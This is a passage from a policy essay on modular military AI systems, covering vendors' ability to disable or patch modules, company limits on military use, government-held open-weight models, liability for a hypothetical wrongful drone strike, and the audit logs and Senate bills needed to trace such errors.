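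The order concerns what a vendor can do, even if the vendor never does it. Assistant B is therefore a problem from the first day, because it runs on its vendor's computers and the vendor can switch it off. A contract clause could forbid that, but the vendor would still be able to do it. Moving the assistant to a government server would remove that ability.

The wording does not make clear what the phrase about knowledge and approval covers. Read literally, it may cover only modifications, in which case the ban on an off switch would be absolute. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) instead applies prior approval to disabling, degrading and modifying. The difference would matter if the army wanted a vendor to have an emergency recall function.

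It is also unclear whether a usage restriction counts as an ability to "prevent use". Anthropic's terms could not physically stop anybody from using Claude, but a company that can sue over a breach has some power to prevent one. Refusals trained into a model raise a similar problem. The memorandum requires AI to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, but it doesn't specify who. A government that wanted to remove a refusal could argue that it should have that ability.

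As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. If vendor A lost its contract this way and officials approved an exception, the brigade could have up to a year to test a replacement.

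The government can still withdraw a model itself. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Washington pulled Fable 5, another Anthropic model, in June 2026. A brigade can therefore lose a module because of a political decision as well as a commercial one.

### When the vendor finds a dangerous fault

Suppose vendor B discovers that its recognition module labels some ambulances as troop carriers at dusk, and it has a corrected version ready. Under NSPM-11, it should not be able to install the correction or switch the module off without the government's approval.

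This rule makes sense even when the vendor is right, because an overnight correction is a swap the officer doesn't know about, and the new version may make mistakes in places the officer has stopped checking. Losing a module during an attack could also be worse than keeping a flawed one.

But waiting for approval can also do harm. If the brigade sees three ambulances a day and the module mislabels one in three as a troop carrier, ten false troop carriers will appear on the officer's screen during a ten-day wait. The memorandum sets no deadline for the government's answer and makes no explicit exception for emergencies. It defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but the rest of the public text never uses the term. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which may cover incident response.

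The memorandum does not prevent vendor B from warning the brigade immediately. The officer could then check every troop carrier by eye, or the brigade could return to an older, government-approved version. This is the best course on a Friday night, and it leaves the decision with the people responsible for the operation.

A vendor may hesitate to give the warning, though, for fear that officials will treat repeated fault reports as a pattern of bad conduct. The memorandum doesn't explicitly protect a company that reports faults. The vendor may also never find the fault. If it can't see how the army uses its module, as Anthropic couldn't, it has to rely on its own tests and on what the army tells it. Cutting off the vendor's access makes the module safer from interference but leaves the people who know it best with less evidence about its mistakes.

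The army could deal with much of this in the contract. Vendor B might have to report within 24 hours any fault that could change a target, and an official with the power to approve a correction or a return to the old version would always be on duty. The contract could also specify that honest reports never count against the vendor. In return, the army would need to send the vendor examples of errors, with the secret details removed.

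### Should companies set limits on military use?

One argument against letting companies limit how the military uses their modules is that voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, but not a chief executive. Another is that a commander needs to know before an operation what every part of the system will do. If six vendors each set their own limits, the brigade has six sets of limits that no commander chose, and each swap changes one of them.

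Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's restrictions. If that is accurate, the arrangement was unworkable for a force under attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms, but an army has good reason to reject even a small chance of having to make such a call.

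On the other side, a use can be lawful and still be beyond what a model can do. The laws of war don't set a maximum error rate for a language model. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail. The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, Anthropic argued instead that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would leave Americans with too little protection.

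"Lawful" is also a looser standard than current Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review for some autonomous weapons, but officials can rewrite or waive it. Anthropic's contract was one of the few limits they could not change by themselves. Most modules in a command post never reach the senior review, and the Pentagon has cut the office that oversees testing, so a vendor's restriction could be the only check left on a particular use.

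A vendor's restrictions would be a weak check, however. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so its restrictions depended on the Pentagon's honesty. An open architecture weakens such restrictions further, because the customer can replace a vendor whose terms it dislikes. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Competition between vendors can lower prices, but it can also reward the vendor that sets the fewest limits.

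Vendors should have to tell the army what they have tested, what they haven't, and where the module fails, but they shouldn't have the power to forbid a use. Somebody in government should have to respond in writing before the army uses the module outside the tested conditions. Elected officials would keep the decision, but they couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them. The army should also build any limit it considers essential into software of its own, such as the monitor that blocks a strike without an officer's approval. The limit would then stay in place when the army changes vendors, whereas a refusal trained into assistant A would be lost when the army replaces that assistant.

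This arrangement works less well for domestic surveillance, where the worry is that officials themselves will go too far. A monitor that the government controls offers little protection against that, so the limit on domestic surveillance belongs in legislation.

### Copies that the government keeps

The government could also run open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and allows them to develop their own where commercial products don't suit the mission.

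An army with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer changes its mind. Testers can also preserve the exact version they approved, and engineers can retrain the model so that its refusals match the army's rules. Contractual limits may remain, since some open-weight models come with licences that restrict their use.

Claude Gov was a closed model, but Anthropic could not reach the version the Pentagon was running, so the Pentagon was already protected from a sudden cut-off. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model is therefore less of a change than it seems. However, the Pentagon still needed Anthropic for the next version. With open weights, the army could improve the model itself or pay another company to do it.

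The drawback is that the army takes over the vendor's work. It needs engineers to retrain the model and fix its faults, and computers to run it. If this costs \$10 million a year, it makes no sense for one brigade, but 40 brigades sharing the model would pay \$250,000 each. The army would also have no outside help when the model fails, and its copy might fall behind commercial models.

Open weights create a security problem as well. An enemy can download the original model and search for inputs that fool it, and many of these may still work after the army has retrained its copy. The army also can't be sure what the developer trained the model to do, because even with full access to the weights, engineers can't read a model's behaviour from them the way they could from ordinary code.

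For most slots, a government-held model is therefore more attractive as a spare than as the main module. The brigade could use the best commercial assistant and keep an open-weight one ready behind the same interface, with its own test results and a few hours of officer training each quarter. The spare might be slower and make more mistakes, but if the vendor withdrew its assistant or a president banned it at short notice, officers would switch to a module they had already used.

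## Who is accountable when a system built from many vendors' modules causes harm?

Under American policy, the officer who approves a strike and the chain of command are responsible for it, even if an error began in a module that a company trained and another office chose. Courts can hold the companies liable only in limited circumstances, and the family of a foreign victim has little chance of winning a case against anyone. Investigators can trace the error to its source only if the command post kept the right records.

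### One wrongful strike

Suppose the brigade replaced recogniser A with recogniser B nine days ago. A farm truck carrying irrigation pipes now stands half hidden under trees near the village.

1. At 14:07:02 recogniser B, which is overconfident about half-hidden vehicles, labels the truck a rocket launcher with a confidence of 0.93.
2. Ranking module C puts confident tracks first, so the truck jumps from ninth place to the top of the list.
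3. At 14:07:04 pairing module A proposes a strike by an armed drone. It speeds up any strike on the top track, so the officer gets 20 seconds to respond instead of two minutes.
4. The officer looks at the label and a small image, and approves the strike at 14:07:19.
5. The drone kills the driver and two passengers.

Only recogniser B produced a factual error, but the other two modules turned that error into an urgent proposal. All three conformed to their interfaces, and three companies supplied them.

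### Who might have to answer for it

| Who | What somebody would have to show |
|---|---|
| Officer who approved the strike | Neglect of a duty or, for a war crime, usually intent |
| Commander | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
| Official who accepted module B | Neglect of a duty to check it |
| Integrator | Negligence or a broken contract, and no valid contractor defence |
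| Each vendor | A defective product or negligence, and no valid contractor defence |
| The state | A violation of the laws of war by its armed forces |

The officer who made the decision is easy to identify but hard to convict. Under US military law, dereliction of duty means wilfully or negligently failing to perform a duty that one knew or should have known about. Under the laws of war, a decision is judged on the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who had 20 seconds to decide and a label with a confidence score of 0.93 therefore has a good defence. In August 2021 American forces in Kabul mistook an aid worker's white Toyota for a car bomb, and their drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found errors and confirmation bias but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

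Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes by their troops if they had effective control of the troops, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies poorly to the farm truck case, because an honest mistake is not normally a crime and recogniser B is not a subordinate. The commander could still be derelict more directly, for example by ordering officers to use B before they had trained on it. After a second such mistake, the commander could no longer claim not to know about the fault.

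The official who accepted module B faces the same dereliction test if in the military, while a civilian would more likely face workplace discipline. The file may not include a senior official's name, because the brigade's drone is exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

The Hague Convention of 1907 makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can identify the guilty person or the faulty module. The state is liable for compensation if its forces violate the convention's rules. But a reasonable mistake may not be a violation, and US law generally bars suits against the government over combat or injuries abroad. The Pentagon can offer a victim's family a voluntary condolence payment without admitting liability.

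### The contractor defence

Companies can rely on a defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash at sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

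- The government approved "reasonably precise specifications".
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

It is unclear how a court would apply this to a trained model, and modular purchasing makes the first condition harder to meet because the government specifies the interface in detail but leaves the inside of the module to the vendor. If the army asked only for a recogniser that fits the interface and finds launchers, it never approved vendor B's choice of the training images that made the recogniser overconfident. Vendor B is in a stronger position if the army agreed that one civilian vehicle in 100 could be mislabelled and the recogniser met that limit, since the army then accepted some errors of this kind.

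The last condition rewards a vendor for reporting its module's faults. It also gives the vendor a reason not to look for them, because the duty to warn covers only dangers the vendor knows about.

In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court limited a related protection for military contractors by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, Winston Hencely was injured in a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016 and sued Fluor, the contractor that had employed the bomber. The Court ruled that federal interests in combat displace state law only if the contractor's conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision". Plaintiffs may now be able to proceed by showing that what the company did differed from what the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield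 Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*.

This matters most for the integrator. Suppose its contract required it to test all six modules together with officers at the screens. If the integrator skipped the test, it failed to meet the contract's requirements, and a suit could go forward. If the army cancelled the test to save time, the integrator can probably claim protection because the decision was the army's.

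Boyle and Hencely were both American servicemen, and the family in the truck would have a harder time holding a vendor liable. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, some of the victims' families sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both the government and the companies in 1992. The Hencely ruling may have weakened some of the reasoning that protected the companies, but a vendor could still argue that the military made the decision to fire. The officer's approval, meant to give a person control over the strike, would be the vendor's best evidence and could therefore also protect it from liability.

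A trial over the farm truck would also be difficult to hold, because it would need classified documents and the cross-examination of commanders. The dissenting judges in the Hencely case warned that suits like Hencely's could require both, according to the law firm Freshfields.

### Blame for what nobody could foresee

The official American position is simpler than the law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that operators and their chain of command, not the software, are accountable for whether the military uses AI tools lawfully.

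This rule makes sense because nobody can punish a recogniser, and because a commander who can't blame the software has a reason to ask how well it works. The rule also stays the same when vendors change. If responsibility moved with every swap, officers might not know from month to month what they had to check.

Critics object that holding a commander or operator responsible can be unfair. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if neither a machine's programmers nor the commander who deploys it can control its choices, nobody can justly be held responsible for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

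The objection applies to the approving officer more than to the people who accepted module B. In the valley with 2,000 civilian vehicles described earlier, B produces about 20 false launchers. If the officers catch 90% of these, the army should expect two wrongful strikes, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

With module A and its two false launchers, the chance would be 19%. An official with B's test results could do this calculation before accepting the module. The official could therefore have known that the day's tracks would probably include a mislabelled truck, though the officer could not have known which track it was. It is fairer to ask the official why B was acceptable than the officer why this label was wrong.

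The same problem arises with data. NOTUS reports that early in the war in Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Whoever approved the strike may have had no way of knowing that someone else had failed to update a record.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a middle course for AI in general. The organisation that uses a system would keep primary responsibility, but regulators would also hold developers and integrators responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control, and capacity to prevent harm. In the case of the truck, vendor B contributed the false label, the official had the test results, and the officer controlled the strike for 15 seconds. The integrator was probably the only party that could foresee what the three modules would do together. The proposal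 would spread responsibility more fairly than the Pentagon's rule does, but it requires much better evidence about who knew what.

### Why developers expect somebody else to check

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. The interviewees generally accepted that AI could cause harm but almost always thought someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

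Interviewees who worked on general tools felt the least responsible. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations from existing parts, said that final responsibility lay with the client that deployed the service. Some interviewees worked for military customers. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality products for the defence industry was relieved that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users. A researcher on military AI worried more about measurable bias in weapons than about whom the customers would aim them at.

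The same attitudes could have been behind the strike on the truck. Vendor B's engineers might have expected the ranking module to allow for doubtful labels, vendor C's engineers might have assumed that a confidence of 0.93 was accurate, and both might have expected an officer to look at the picture. Each group could defend that division of labour as good engineering.

The study also found exceptions, including one team that removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face-detection tool into one for identifying people. Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward: letting each company in the chain add to a shared document about a model's flaws, strengthening the contracts and contacts between companies, or giving up modularity and building each system with the people it will affect. The second suits an army best. The army could, for example, require vendor B's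 engineers to explain their error data to vendor C's before anybody connects the two modules.

These interviews are good evidence of how developers think about responsibility, but not of how often modular systems cause harm. Widder and Nafus recruited some of the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and 26 of the 27 were men. The study had no comparison group of engineers who build closed systems, and those engineers might pass on responsibility just as readily. A defence contract can also impose duties that an open-source project doesn't.

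Later research has found similar problems in AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide models, data and tools. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which companies can plausibly blame one another because there are few common standards and little robust record-keeping. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails, including gaps between organisations and the inability to trace an outcome to its cause. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still treats diffused responsibility as a central problem.

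Swaps make this worse because the companies in the chain keep changing. A legal review in Jotwell lists perpetual change among four features of these supply chains that make it harder to hold anyone accountable. By the time an investigator asks about the truck, the brigade may have replaced recogniser B, and its vendor may no longer have a contract.

### A command system without a log

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, shows how easily a record can be missing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Army requires an open architecture so that later upgrades can come from any supplier. Anduril won a \$100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and other partners.

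On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo advising the Army to treat the prototype as a "very high risk". Breaking Defense first reported the memo, and Mike Stone of Reuters described its main findings:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or duties.
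- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted applications from other companies that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 that still needed assessment.

"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," the memo warned.

The memo concerned an early prototype and was mainly about spies and hackers, but the same gaps would make a mistaken strike very hard to investigate. Suppose somebody had shortened the review time for top-ranked tracks from two minutes to 20 seconds on the morning of the strike. With open access and no log, anybody with a login could have done it. The only record would be the officer's approval, if the system kept even that, so the officer would probably take the blame.

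The Army says it dealt with the problems. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Reuters that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security risks. Garciga said the Army worked with the developer to do so, according to Collins (2025). The technology news site dev.ua reports that officials said they had fixed the problems immediately. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports more cautiously that the Army said it had mitigated several risks.

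Security reviews are meant to find such faults in prototypes, so the memo is partly a sign that the Army's checks worked. However, Chiulli also wrote that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. The pressure to add capabilities has continued, and by August 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

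About four months before the memo, the U.S. Army's *Business System Application Layer Audit Log Policy* (2025) gave instructions for logging activity in business applications, partly to help investigate security incidents. A log made for that purpose would show who logged in and what they opened, but reconstructing a strike requires much more information.

### What a record of the strike must hold

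| Item | In the case of the truck | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Module versions | The exact version in each slot, and who accepted it | Which software was running |
| Inputs | The camera images and radar reports, with their times | Whether the evidence was already misleading |
| Outputs | "Rocket launcher", first place, armed drone | Where the mistake entered |
| Confidence | 0.93, with "truck" second at 0.05 | Whether the module signalled any doubt |
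| Settings | A 20-second limit, and who set it | Whether somebody had shortened the review |
| What the officer saw | A copy of the screen, with the image at its actual size | Whether the pipes were visible |
| What the officer did | Approved after 15 seconds without enlarging the image | Whether the officer tried to check |

Each version of a module needs a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software itself, because a vendor could change the module without changing its version number. The record of what the officer's screen displayed is the easiest to forget. The saved camera image might show the pipes clearly at full size, but it would be unfair to use that image as evidence against an officer who saw only a thumbnail.

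Storage is not a serious obstacle. If the command post handles 1,000 tracks a day and saves ten megabytes of images and messages for each, it needs ten gigabytes a day, or about 3.7 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A continuous video feed at five megabits a second needs more, 54 gigabytes a day, so the brigade might keep the full video for a month and only the relevant clips after that.

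With such a record, engineers can replay the strike and change one module at a time. When they put recogniser A back, it labels the truck correctly and nobody proposes a strike. With B in place, a different ranking module leaves the truck in ninth place, and a different pairing module gives the officer two minutes. The replay therefore shows that all three modules were necessary for the strike to happen as it did, though only one of them produced a false statement. How to divide the blame depends on what each company had promised and had reason to know, which the replay cannot show.

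A replay also requires the old software. If module B ran on its vendor's computers and the vendor has since updated it, the army may have nothing to replay unless the contract required the vendor to keep every version. Some models give different answers to the same input, so the record must also include any random values the module used.

A record can show that the image was on the screen for 15 seconds, but not that the officer looked at it or what the officer was thinking. Officers who know that investigators will read the log may also open every image for half a second to protect themselves, which would make the log look better without making the strikes safer.

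### Records and incident reports in the Senate bills

Two Senate bills from June 2026 would require much of this record. One, by Senator Mark Kelly, would make the Pentagon keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail to review an engagement afterward. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", the same qualification that weakens the modularity law.

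The bill would also create a central incident repository that would cover cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Recording near misses is valuable because they are much more common than wrongful strikes. In the valley with 20 false launchers, the officers catch 18 and miss two. Recording only the strikes would produce two reports about module B, while including near misses could produce 20, and the first might arrive before anybody died.

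Officers have to be willing to report, though. Kelly's bill would let operators raise concerns about reliability or confusing screens without fear of reprisal, and it would model the repository on aviation safety reporting. In the American system, which NASA runs, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An officer who nearly approved a strike on a farm truck would need similar protection.

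Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) goes further on responsibility. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify a "designated commander" as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. It covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to prioritise or recommend targets, so it would probably apply to the brigade's drone. The records would have to include the designated commander's identity, and operators would need a system with secure logging.

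This would make someone responsible, but perhaps the wrong person. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain who has operational or administrative command authority over the weapon. Taken literally, this definition could mean a general hundreds of kilometres away who has never heard of recogniser B. One argument for the rule is that a general can demand better testing. But if the general had no reason to suspect a fault, the bill would only make a more senior person the crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

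Neither bill explicitly requires a record of module versions. The phrase "decision logic" could cover them, but a programme office could also satisfy it with a general description of how recognisers work. Adding "the version and settings of each software component" would make the requirement explicit.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Kelly had a provision on human responsibility added to the annual defence bill. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft includes both the targeting records and the incident repository. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong safeguards in the final act. None of this appears to be law as of early December.

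### How modules can make a fault easier to trace

Modularity can also improve accountability. In a closed system, the contractor may be the only one able to see how the truck's images led to a proposed strike. In an open system, the label, the rank and the proposed weapon each cross an interface that the government owns, so the army can log them without asking any vendor's permission. An investigator can then see within minutes that the recogniser labelled the truck a launcher.

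The army can also act on what it finds by removing recogniser B that evening and putting A back, while keeping the rest of the command post running. A vendor has a strong reason to fix its mistakes if it knows they are visible and its module is easy to replace. Widder and Nafus criticise modular thinking, but they cite older studies in which modular software was easier to repair. They add that the evidence is mixed and that some researchers blame errors on the connections between modules.

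Hopkins and colleagues, who described the "nobody's fault" environment, count a lack of modularity among the weaknesses of AI supply chains. On this view, responsibility gets lost when companies build on one another's models and data in ways that nobody can separate. By the same reasoning, a command post with six clearly bounded slots would be an improvement over such a supply chain.

This argument is convincing for a plain error such as the false label. It is weaker when a module has adapted to another module's mistakes, because every message in the log can look normal. If the ranking module had learned from recogniser A's output, the log would show how it used B's labels but not why. A single contractor would also be easier to sue or penalise, since it could not blame another company's module.

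The benefit depends on the government owning the log as well as the interface. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer, the software through which applications share information, under an enterprise contract worth up to \$20 billion over ten years, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A company in that position could hold the evidence about its own products and its competitors'. The Army should keep a separate copy of the log that no vendor can alter.
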